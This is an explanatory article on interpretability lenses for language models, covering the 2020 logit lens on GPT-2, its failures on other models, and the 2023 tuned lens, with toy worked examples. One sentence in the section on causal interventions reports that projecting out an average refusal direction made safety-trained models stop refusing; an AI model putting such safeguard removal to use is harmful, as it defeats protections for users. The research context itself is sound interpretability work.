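# The logit lens and its descendants: reading a language model's unspoken words from its intermediate layers

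## How a language model turns its internal state into a next word

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, each of which revises a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The model normally uses only the last layer's vector to predict the next word. A lens is a fixed map that takes the vector from a middle layer and returns a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of words that a person can read. The logit lens, the first of these methods, dates from 2020, the tuned lens from 2023 and the Jacobian lens from 2026. Researchers have used them to follow a prediction as it forms and, more recently, to look for things that a model works out but leaves out of its answer. How strongly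 such a list counts as evidence depends on what the numbers in the vector represent and how the model normally turns them into a word.

### Tokens, positions and the running sum

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. At each token's position in a text, the model gives a probability distribution for the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. To write, a program draws a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

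Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. A transformer first looks up a vector, called the embedding, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the next steps in terms that much later work has adopted. Each position has its own residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. If x is the vector before a layer and F(x) is the layer's output, the vector afterwards is x + F(x). The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation.

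Each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and an attention block, which combines information from different positions. The feed-forward block multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the activations at all those positions by a learned matrix, averages the results according to the weights, and adds the average to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights determine where information comes from and the matrix determines what information moves, and that one can study the two separately.

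Given the prompt "The colour of the fourth planet from the sun is", a language model predicts the next word from the activation at "is". At the start of the stack, an activation encodes little more than the identity of its own token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. Attention heads must therefore carry everything about planets to that last position. They move information only from earlier positions to later ones, so a change to the activation at "planet" can alter the model's predictions there and at every later position, but not the prediction after "fourth". One activation may thus affect words that the model produces much later, and the Jacobian lens depends on this.

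*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large current model from the company DeepSeek. The bigger version, V4-Pro, has 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each layer takes in a vector of 7,168 numbers per position.

That model also keeps four parallel streams at each position instead of a single running sum. Before each layer, it blends the four into one input vector. Afterwards, it distributes the layer's output among the streams and mixes them with a small matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, still treat plain residual addition as the backbone of modern language models, but they note that several recent models have adopted a simpler multi-stream design that carries each stream over unmixed. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer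 directly to several. Anyone building a lens for such a model would first have to choose which stream, or which blend of streams, to read.

### From the last activation to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalises the activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, and divides by the root mean square instead. With either method, doubling every number in the activation leaves the normalised result unchanged, so the result depends only on the vector's direction.

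The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the normalised vector into scores. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token, its logit, is the inner product of the token's row with the vector: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. Finally, the softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

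p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A toy model with a two-number state and three tokens shows the procedure, apart from normalisation. Suppose the final state is (0, 2).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| red | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.87 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

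The logit of "red", for instance, is 0 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The three exponentials add up to about 8.52, so the probability of "red" is 7.39 divided by 8.52, or about 0.87. (The probabilities sum to slightly more than one because of rounding.) The model would most likely continue with "red".

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 7 and 3 give the same probabilities as 0, 2 and −2. The model also cannot adjust one token's logit in isolation, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, adding (1, 0) to the state raises the logit for "Mars" by one and lowers that for "the" by one. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. V4-Pro has roughly eighteen tokens for every number in the vector that a layer takes in.

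Ferrando and colleagues explain how to split the logits into contributions from each component of the model. The final state is a sum and multiplication by W_U is linear, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component. With normalisation, this holds if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. If a single attention head had supplied (0, 1.5) of the final (0, 2), it would account for 1.5 of the 2 points in the score for "red". Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. It is "direct" because it leaves out whatever the head contributed by changing the input of later layers.

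### Why the states in the middle are hard to read

W_U lets us interpret the last activation as a prediction of the next word, but the model has no matching matrix for earlier activations. A person can't tell what one of them represents by reading its 7,168 numbers.

In principle, a single coordinate of the residual stream need not stand for anything definite. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. If we rotate the final state and all three rows of W_U by 90 degrees in the toy model, the state (0, 2) becomes (−2, 0) and the row for "red" becomes (−1, 0). Their inner product is still 2, and the other two logits are also unchanged. So the 2 in the second slot meant "red" only relative to a particular W_U. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports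 that some coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the way Adam, a common training algorithm, scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. This is little help in reading activations, because we still don't know what such a coordinate stands for.

The rotation also shows why applying W_U, which is fitted to the last layer, to a middle layer can give the wrong word. Suppose a middle layer already holds the answer "red", but in the rotated form (−2, 0), which a later layer will rotate back. Applying W_U directly would give "Mars" a logit of −2, "red" 0 and "the" 2, so the readout would rank "the" first even though the layer holds "red".

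Training does not rule out such a case, because it only adjusts the weights so that the final probabilities fit the tokens that follow in the training text. A middle layer can leave its results in any form that later layers can use. In their course notes *Lenses*, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) use the term representational drift for the resulting mismatch between the hidden states in the middle layers and the input the final layer requires.

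However, the stream is a running sum. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a contribution that favours "red" at the end may well have been present, in the same direction, many layers earlier. This is why the logit lens could work, though only experiments can show how far this holds for a given model and layer.

A further difficulty is that many components share the stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a feed-forward block typically has four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers, all communicating through the same vector. They also found that the embeddings and unembeddings of tokens lie mostly in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest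 free for other information. Much of what an activation carries may thus have little bearing on the score of any word.

### Reading a state and changing it

The traditional tool for this problem is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as a sentence's sentiment or a word's part of speech. High accuracy on sentences outside its training data shows that the property can be recovered from the activations. Goswami and Bompilwar mention as drawbacks that each layer needs its own probe and that someone has to choose the labels in advance. A lens uses the vocabulary as its labels, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest viewing W_U itself as a probe with one class for every token.

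A successful probe shows that a model's activations correlate with the labels, but not that the model uses the property when it makes its prediction. Information can be present in a state as a by-product that no later layer depends on. A flexible enough probe could also have learned the task by itself, so its success may not even show that the model did the work. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on randomised labels for comparison, but no control of this kind can show whether the model uses the property.

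A causal test changes the state and looks at what happens to the output. Three such interventions recur in research on lenses:

- Ablation removes a direction or a component from the state. Removing the "red" direction from (0, 2) leaves (0, 0), and each token gets a probability of one third.
- Steering adds a multiple of some direction. Adding three times the row for "Mars" gives (3, 2), and the probability of "Mars" rises from 0.12 to 0.73.
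- A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts' directions and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Here it turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and "Mars" takes over the 0.87 that belonged to "red".

In the toy model these are just arithmetic, because no layer comes after the final state. They become experiments when a researcher changes an activation in a middle layer and lets the remaining layers run on the result. Ferrando and colleagues collect several examples. Subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction from the residual stream made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, projected that direction out of every component's output, and found that models with safety training no longer refused. A related technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one run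 into another. For example, putting the right component's output from "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

Researchers often use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to quantify an intervention's effect on a model's predictions. For an original distribution p and an altered distribution q, it is Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p favoured. The ablation of "red" above, which flattened 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02 into three equal parts, has a KL divergence of about 0.66 with natural logarithms. The measure covers the whole vocabulary and doesn't require a correct answer, so it can be used on weak models.

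Peng and colleagues studied a model with 781 million parameters and four residual streams. They set two streams to zero, measured the KL divergence from the normal output, then restored one of the two and measured again. Streams 1 and 3 had relatively similar representations, but restoring stream 3 alone reduced the divergence by 82 per cent on average across the layers, while restoring stream 1 alone reduced it by 67 per cent. This gap shows that correlational and causal evidence can differ, since comparing the contents of the two streams would have given no reason to expect it.

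Causal tests have weaknesses too. Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state that never arises in normal use, so the damage reflects that unusual state as much as the lost information. Substituting an average, or an activation from another real input, is a milder form of the same intervention. Ferrando and colleagues also cite evidence that later components sometimes compensate for an ablation, which makes a component that the model normally relies on look unnecessary.

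The conclusion a researcher can draw from an experiment depends on which change in the output they look for. To answer "red" when asked the colour of the fourth planet, a model would presumably have to arrive at Mars as an intermediate concept, although the name occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a probe or a lens finds Mars in a middle activation, this shows only that an observer can read the word from the state. If steering along the same direction makes the model likelier to say "Mars", the direction has a causal effect on the word. Neither result shows that the model uses the planet to find the colour. To test that, a researcher would have to replace Mars with another planet, such as Neptune, and see whether the answer changes to "blue". Even then, the Neptune direction might favour "blue" regardless of the question. A second prompt asking how many moons the planet has would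 help to rule this out, because the same replacement should then change the number in the answer.

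## The 2020 logit lens: applying GPT-2's final readout to its middle layers

The simplest way to read a middle activation is to treat it as if it were the last one. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. The post's main examples come from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method applied only the model's own final step to the middle activations, with no extra training or chosen labels, yet many of the words it produced made sense as continuations of the text.

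### From one formula to a grid of words

Let h_l be the activation after layer l at some position. The logit lens turns it into a probability distribution over the vocabulary:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the normalisation that usually follows the last layer. If l is the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction. For any earlier l, it gives the prediction of a shorter model made of the first l layers followed directly by the final readout.

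To use the lens, a researcher runs the model once on a text, saves the activation at every layer and position, and applies the formula to each one. The usual display is a grid with a column for each position and a row for each layer, and each cell shows the most probable token. Each column shows how the top token at that position changes from layer to layer.

The toy model with the tokens "Mars", "red" and "the" can illustrate one column. Suppose that it has three layers, which leave the following states at the word "is" (again without normalisation):

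| After layer | State | Mars | red | the | Rank of "red" | KL divergence from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, −1.5) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

The top word is first "the", then "Mars", then "red". The post also uses the two measures on the right. The rank is the position of the model's final top word in each layer's list. The KL divergence compares the whole final distribution (p) with the layer's (q).

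*VISIT* (2023), like most later work, uses GPT-2's complete final normalisation, while nostalgebraist's plots leave out the normalisation's learned scale and offset. Leaving them out can change a ranking. In the toy model, the state (1, 2) favours "red" over "Mars" by 2 to 1, but if a learned scale multiplied the second number by 0.4, "Mars" would win by 1 to 0.8. A replication with the full normalisation may therefore not match every cell of the original grids.

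GPT-2 also uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. One commenter doubted this because the Hugging Face code gives the two matrices different names. Nostalgebraist replied that OpenAI's code defines the matrix once and uses it twice. In the post, nostalgebraist calls the matrix a dictionary that translates between tokens and vectors in either direction. If it translates correctly at the beginning and end of the stack, it is reasonable to try it in between.

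### GPT-2's early guesses

The first grids in the post cover part of the abstract of the paper introducing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. They show twenty consecutive tokens, though the model's input also included all the preceding text. The input tokens run along the bottom, and the tokens that actually came next run along the top. An outline marks each cell whose highest-ranked token already matches the model's final prediction.

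After "We train GPT-3", the early guess was "000", as though the name were GPT-3000. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses were "enormous" and "massive", both adjectives that accurately describe GPT-3. After the abstract's next fragment, "aut", an early layer guessed "oreceptor", which would make the biological term "autoreceptor", and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million". The final output was a comma, but the abstract continues with "billion", so a middle layer's guess can match the final output and still be wrong.

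Nostalgebraist describes a typical progression in these columns. The first few layers sometimes give nonsense. Later layers give shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register but little else, and the layers after those give better guesses. Some columns skip a stage.

Looking only at each layer's top word understates how early a prediction forms, since the model's final choice may already rank second or third. Nostalgebraist therefore also plotted the rank of the final choice at each layer, and found that by the middle layers the model had usually narrowed the options drastically, even if the leading candidates weren't yet in their final order. The KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final output also fell smoothly through most of the layers.

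These results all come from coloured plots of a few passages. The post gives no averages over a larger body of text, so it doesn't show how often GPT-2's predictions settle by the middle layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) later compared the method with a trained alternative in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They describe GPT-2's predictions as converging roughly monotonically on the final answer, but they found the lens unreliable on several other families of models.

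Even within the post, repeated text behaved differently. One prompt explained that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter, then continued, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked low until the last layers. Another passage repeated itself many times. Readouts from the upper half of the network showed the pattern, but those from the lower half did not, even after several repetitions. Nostalgebraist found this surprising, because a simple rule for continuing repetitions would have been enough. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports similar behaviour on some tasks that require a model to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The early and middle layers may give a nearly flat distribution, and a specific prediction appears only in the last few layers.

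### What happened to the input token

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so one can apply the lens even before the first layer. The embedding of "plasma" is also the row of W_U that scores "plasma", so the readout there gives almost all the probability to the token the model has just read. Nostalgebraist expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers to resemble the output, with a gradual change in the middle.

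In the plots, the KL divergence from the final output was far above 30 at the embedding, beyond the maximum of nostalgebraist's colour scale. It dropped abruptly after the first layer and then declined smoothly. nostalgebraist concluded that the first layer's output was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It isn't symmetric, and a small divergence from A to B and from B to C does not guarantee a small one from A to C. The asymmetry can be large. If one distribution gives 0.998 to a single token and 0.001 to each of two others, and a second gives one third to each, the divergence is about 1.1 with the peaked distribution as p and about 3.5 with the even one as p. The readout at the embedding is extremely peaked, so as q it will have a very large divergence from almost any final output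 that doesn't repeat the current token. Part of the large jump after the first layer was therefore due to the choice of measure.

Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested comparing every layer with the input instead, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. If p puts all its probability on the input token, only one term of the sum Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i) remains, and the divergence reduces to −log q(input token). The new comparison therefore roughly measures how probable each layer makes the input token.

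There was still a sudden change after the embedding, but it was far smaller, and no value in the plot reached 30. The input token also fell quickly in rank, but its rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a list of 50,257. This pattern varied a good deal between tokens. The token's identity could not fully explain the variation, because the first, second and third commas in the GPT-3 passage followed very different courses.

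The first "plasma" in the other prompt kept a strikingly high rank. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. If so, "G" and "PT" should also have stayed readable at their first appearance in the GPT-3 passage, but they didn't. One well-preserved word is also weak evidence for a general mechanism.

A low rank also doesn't mean that the model has thrown the token away. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, no two input texts give a transformer the same sequence of internal states. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding a collision, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets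 all the conditions of the proof. The input therefore remains recoverable in principle from states in which the logit lens shows almost nothing of it. (The proof doesn't imply that the later layers can easily use this information, only that it is there.)

### Why the last layer's matrix can read earlier layers

Nostalgebraist acknowledged that the lens would fail on a model that rotated its activations from layer to layer, as in the earlier toy example. When a commenter, Chris Krapu, later asked why GPT-2's coordinates should keep their meaning across layers, nostalgebraist replied in one line that the model has residual connections.

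This refers to the running sum. If F_k is the output of layer k, and L is the number of layers, the last activation is

h_L = h_l + F_(l+1) + F_(l+2) + … + F_L

In GPT-2, the final state h_L is exactly h_l plus one term from each later layer, because each layer normalises only the copy of the stream it takes as input, not the stream itself. As Belrose and colleagues point out, the logit lens keeps h_l and sets the later terms to zero. Four layers from the end, it leaves out only four terms. Unless those are large, h_l will point in much the same direction as h_L, and the two readouts will be similar.

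The post's second consideration is weight decay, a penalty commonly used in training transformers that grows with the square of the weights. If a computation has to change some quantity by 4, and the required weight is proportional to the change, a single layer would incur a penalty of 4² = 16, while four layers that each change it by 1 would incur a total of only 4 × 1² = 4. Weight decay therefore favours many small revisions over one large one. Nostalgebraist called the combination "a good story", which seems about right, because it makes gradual change plausible without proving that GPT-2 had to learn it.

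This argument is much weaker for early layers. After layer 2 of 48, the lens leaves out 46 terms, and nothing in the equation requires their sum to be small or to point in the same direction as h_2. GPT-2's activations also tend to grow in length with depth, so an early layer's activation may make up only a small part of the final sum.

Belrose and colleagues note that setting the later layers' contribution to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because those layers may contribute something similar on every text. Suppose the last layer of the toy model always adds (2, 0). A state of (0, 1) just before it becomes (2, 1), and the model outputs "Mars", which beats "red" by 2 to 1. The logit lens leaves out the added (2, 0) and gives "red". The Jacobian lens estimates the later layers' average effect on small changes to the state, and is the same as the logit lens if the later layers leave those changes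 unaltered.

Residual addition also cannot explain why GPT-2's early layers looked more like the output than the input. The embedding is the first term in the sum, so if addition makes late layers resemble the output, it should also make early layers resemble the input.

That is roughly what happens in BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in blanks. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied BERT's output layer to its middle layers some months before nostalgebraist's post, as a later commenter noticed. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* reports that for most of the models tested, the middle layers gave back more than 80 per cent of the input tokens correctly. For instance, layer 5 turned "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" into "it was s a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements". The training task offers a natural explanation for the contrast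 with GPT-2. BERT's target at each position is the word that belongs there, so a state that resembles the input already resembles the right output, whereas GPT-2 has to produce the next word.

However, the larger BERT did much worse than the smaller one, especially in its early layers, although both have residual connections and normalisation. Kao and colleagues concluded that these features alone do not guarantee that a middle layer will be readable. The running sum makes the logit lens possible, but whether the lens works at a given depth depends on what the layers have learned to add.

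### A guess under revision, and the rival explanations

Nostalgebraist interpreted the results to mean that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction almost at once and refines it in the remaining layers, and speculated that the model "thinks in predictive space". An activation at position i starts as token i and has to become a prediction of token i+1 by the last layer. The longer it stays in a form that resembles the input, the fewer layers are left for producing the output.

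In the comments, nostalgebraist described a problem with this arrangement. Suppose that at position i the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Predictions at later positions may depend on that token. But by the late layers, position i contains a bad guess about it, and position i+1, where the token entered the model, already contains a guess about the following one. The early layers at position i+1 can't make an exception for such a token, because they run before the final prediction at position i exists. Nostalgebraist had considered feeding the real tokens back into the late layers during generation, so that this information would be available there. The "plasma" prompt was evidence against the need for this, since GPT-2 evidently copied a word that it had no obvious way to keep. Nostalgebraist did not know how it did so.

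Nostalgebraist doubted one possible answer, that GPT-2 preserves "plasma" as a prediction of the kind of word that comes after it. Such a prediction would identify the token nearly as well as its own embedding does. But GPT-2's layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn the correspondence between tokens and predictions separately. The earliest readouts should also look like sensible guesses from one word without context. They often do, but just as often they are words like "Garland" that have no apparent connection with the text.

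Another commenter proposed that the input might be stored in parts of the activation that hardly affect the output, and suggested testing this by training a linear model to reconstruct the input from each layer. Nostalgebraist doubted that the activation had room to spare, since its 1,600 numbers already had to serve about 50,000 tokens, but suggested an alternative that nobody in the thread tested. Most tokens are practically impossible in a given context, so the model could use their directions for unrelated intermediate results and subtract those results before the end. The lens would then show a word at a middle layer that had nothing to do with what the model was computing, a possibility that bears on every later use of the lens.

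A third commenter wasn't surprised by the jump after the first layer, because that layer introduces context. The embedding represents a single word, while the first layer can combine information from hundreds of words. Riccardo Volpato compared the late recovery of "plasma" with earlier findings about models that fill in blanks, whose middle layers partly lose a token's identity and whose top layers recreate it. The earlier work hadn't found this pattern in models like GPT-2, and Volpato wondered whether it appears when such models are large enough.

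Later work on GPT-2 Small suggests a different account of the first layer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports removing the original token embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first feed-forward block. The model's average prediction error fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. In tasks that depend on a token's identity, the output of that first block often matters more than the embedding. The first layer seems to write a second version of the token, which the rest of the model uses instead of the original.

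This is consistent with GPT-2's shared matrix, which makes a token's embedding also the direction that raises that token's score as the next word. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, so leaving the embedding in place would push the output towards a usually wrong answer. Storing the same information in another direction could avoid that effect. This explanation is inferred from one small model, but it would account for both the quick disappearance of the input and the later copying of "plasma".

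The current token's disappearance is also informative only because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that in models that learn separate matrices, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely at right angles. The logit lens would therefore generally fail to show the current token in those models even before the first layer, when the activation contains little besides that token's embedding.

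### What follows from a top-ranked word

The top word at a middle layer is the one with the largest inner product with the normalised activation, so the model would choose it if the remaining layers were removed. GPT-2 was never trained to answer at layer 20, so this choice isn't a belief that the full model holds at that point, though explanations of the lens often describe it as what the model would say if it had to answer now, as *PatchLens* (2026) does. Some word also has to rank first even when the activation contains nothing that W_U can decode, and "Garland" may have ranked first only for this reason.

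The lens's probabilities are less reliable than the words it produces. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that the lens can be poorly calibrated, especially at early layers. The study analyzes only the last ten layers and treats the results as an indication of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of causes.

A top rank also doesn't reliably predict the model's final output. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word, and in the post's own grid, a comma replaced "million". A word's absence from the top ranks doesn't show that the model lacks the information, either. GPT-2 must have carried some representation of "plasma" through the layers where the word ranked low, or it could not have produced the word at the end.

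The toy column has "Mars" at the top after layer 2 and "red" after layer 3. The model may have first identified the planet and then used it to find the colour. Or "Mars" may have been a poor first guess at the answer, which the last layer discarded while it computed "red" from the other words in the prompt. Both processes would give the same readout, and nostalgebraist's experiments could not have distinguished them because they changed no activations.

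## Where the logit lens failed, and the tuned lens of 2023

GPT-2 was a favourable case for the logit lens. In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* about a second notebook, which tried the method on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including the GPT-Neo family from the research group EleutherAI. According to Belrose and colleagues, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, and so tried keeping the model's last layer. The new version ran the middle activation h_l through the last layer, L, before the final readout, so it decoded h_l + F_L(h_l) instead of h_l. This would help if much of the conversion of activations into a form that W_U can read happens in GPT-Neo's last layer.

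The repair only partly worked. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with the last layer kept. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token fell quickly in rank after the first layer. The lens therefore shows different kinds of information in different models.

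### Drift and bias

Belrose and colleagues identified two faults in the logit lens. One is representational drift, in which the same feature lies along different directions at different layers, as in the toy model whose middle layer held "red" in a rotated form. To measure drift, they computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B, the largest in a set of models EleutherAI built for interpretability research. This matrix records how much each coordinate of the activations varies over a body of text, and which coordinates vary together. They then treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. The similarity is 1 if the activations at both layers vary in the same pattern.

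Two coordinates, which first appear at layer 4, initially dominated the comparison because their variance is so large. Earlier work had named such coordinates "rogue dimensions". They can also disrupt a lens directly, because normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates when one is huge. Once Belrose and colleagues removed the two coordinates, the similarity between layers declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which is the layer W_U fits.

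This is only indirect evidence of drift, because covariance shows which directions vary but not what they represent. If the toy model's two coordinates varied equally and independently, a 90-degree rotation would move every feature but leave the covariance matrix unchanged. Conversely, a layer that added new information without moving any existing feature would change the matrix.

The other fault is bias. A lens is unbiased if every token's average probability over many texts is the same in the lens's output as in the model's. Suppose the model gives "the" 5 per cent on average, while the lens at layer 10 gives it 40 per cent. Anyone who knows this can predict, before seeing the text, that the probability of "the" will fall in later layers. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, since others could profit by betting against them. Belrose and colleagues therefore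 argue that one can't interpret the logit lens's successive readouts as a belief that changes in response to new evidence.

Bias here is the KL divergence between the model's average output distribution and the lens's average distribution. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the model's last layer was kept. This means the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own probabilities. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

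Low bias alone does not make a good lens, because a lens that always returned the model's average token frequencies, whatever the activation, would have no bias.

### One trained map per layer

The tuned lens inserts a trained step before the final readout:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Here A_l is a square matrix and b_l is a vector, and each layer has its own pair. Multiplying by the matrix and adding the vector is an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call each layer's map a translator.

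The vector b_l accounts for what the later layers add on average. In the earlier example where the last layer always adds (2, 0), choosing b = (2, 0) recovers the model's answer. The matrix A_l can rotate, stretch or mix directions. A matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns the rotated state (−2, 0) back into (0, 2), which W_U decodes as "red".

Training adjusts only the translators and leaves the language model unchanged. The loss is the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over the training text. The lens therefore learns to match the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. If a text continues with "red" but the model predicted "blue", a lens that gives "blue" has the lower loss. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a probe trained on the real next tokens might learn things that the model had not.

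Where possible, they trained on text set aside from the language model's own training data. For BLOOM and GPT-2 they used the Pile, a large public collection of text. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Each translator began as the identity, with b_l at zero, so the tuned lens started out as the logit lens.

The paper lists the need for training as a limitation, since the logit lens works on any model without it. But training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors, and Belrose and colleagues published ready-made lenses for commonly used models.

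The researchers could instead have trained a new unembedding matrix for every layer, as some older probes do. For the largest GPT-2, each matrix would contain about 80 million numbers, compared with 2.6 million for a translator. In their experience, the larger matrices needed considerably more training steps and bigger batches, and often made worse predictions.

### How much better it predicts

Perplexity measures how well a lens predicts the actual next token. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the lens gives to that token. A perplexity of 20 means the lens is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues evaluated each lens on 16.4 million tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its results also varied less between separately trained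 models, and it had significantly less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The tuned lens also had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens on BLOOM 560M, one of the models on which the logit lens had failed. This was true with and without the last layer, so the translators provide a benefit that nostalgebraist's repair does not.

Belrose and colleagues also tested translators on layers they weren't trained for. In Pythia 12B this raised the loss only modestly, especially between nearby layers. The increase tended to be larger when the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and the increase was −0.78). These results support gradual drift more directly than the covariance matrices do, because a translator would not have worked on neighbouring layers if the directions that matter for prediction had moved abruptly from one layer to the next.

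A lens trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of that model. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

Belrose and colleagues interpret the readouts from successive layers as refinements of one prediction. To test this on Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's addition to the residual stream with the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase the prediction error fastest. At every layer, the addition pointed at least slightly against the gradient in at least 95 per cent of cases. When they removed layers one at a time, only removing the first seriously harmed performance.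 But the cosine similarity between addition and gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. This means at most a quarter of one per cent of an addition's squared length lay along the gradient, so the layers may also do much besides improving the current prediction.

### Testing whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions

Belrose and colleagues ran a three-step experiment to check whether the tuned lens, like some probes, relies on features that the model doesn't use.

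They first found the directions the lens depends on, using a procedure called causal basis extraction. To erase a direction, they replace an activation's component along it with the average component over the dataset. A direction's influence is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure. An optimiser searches for the most influential direction, then repeatedly for the most influential one at right angles to those already found. This is slow because a full basis contains as many directions as the activation has numbers, and they list this as another limitation.

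The researchers then erased the same directions from the model itself, one at a time. They did this at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, at every position in the text, then let the remaining layers run and measured how much the model's final output changed.

Finally, they compared the two sets of effects. The rank correlation was 0.89, so directions that influenced the lens more also tended to influence the model more. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

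Replacing a component's output with its average instead of zero matters most when that output hardly varies. Later layers may rely on it as a constant, so setting it to zero would make the component look important even though it carries almost no information about the text.

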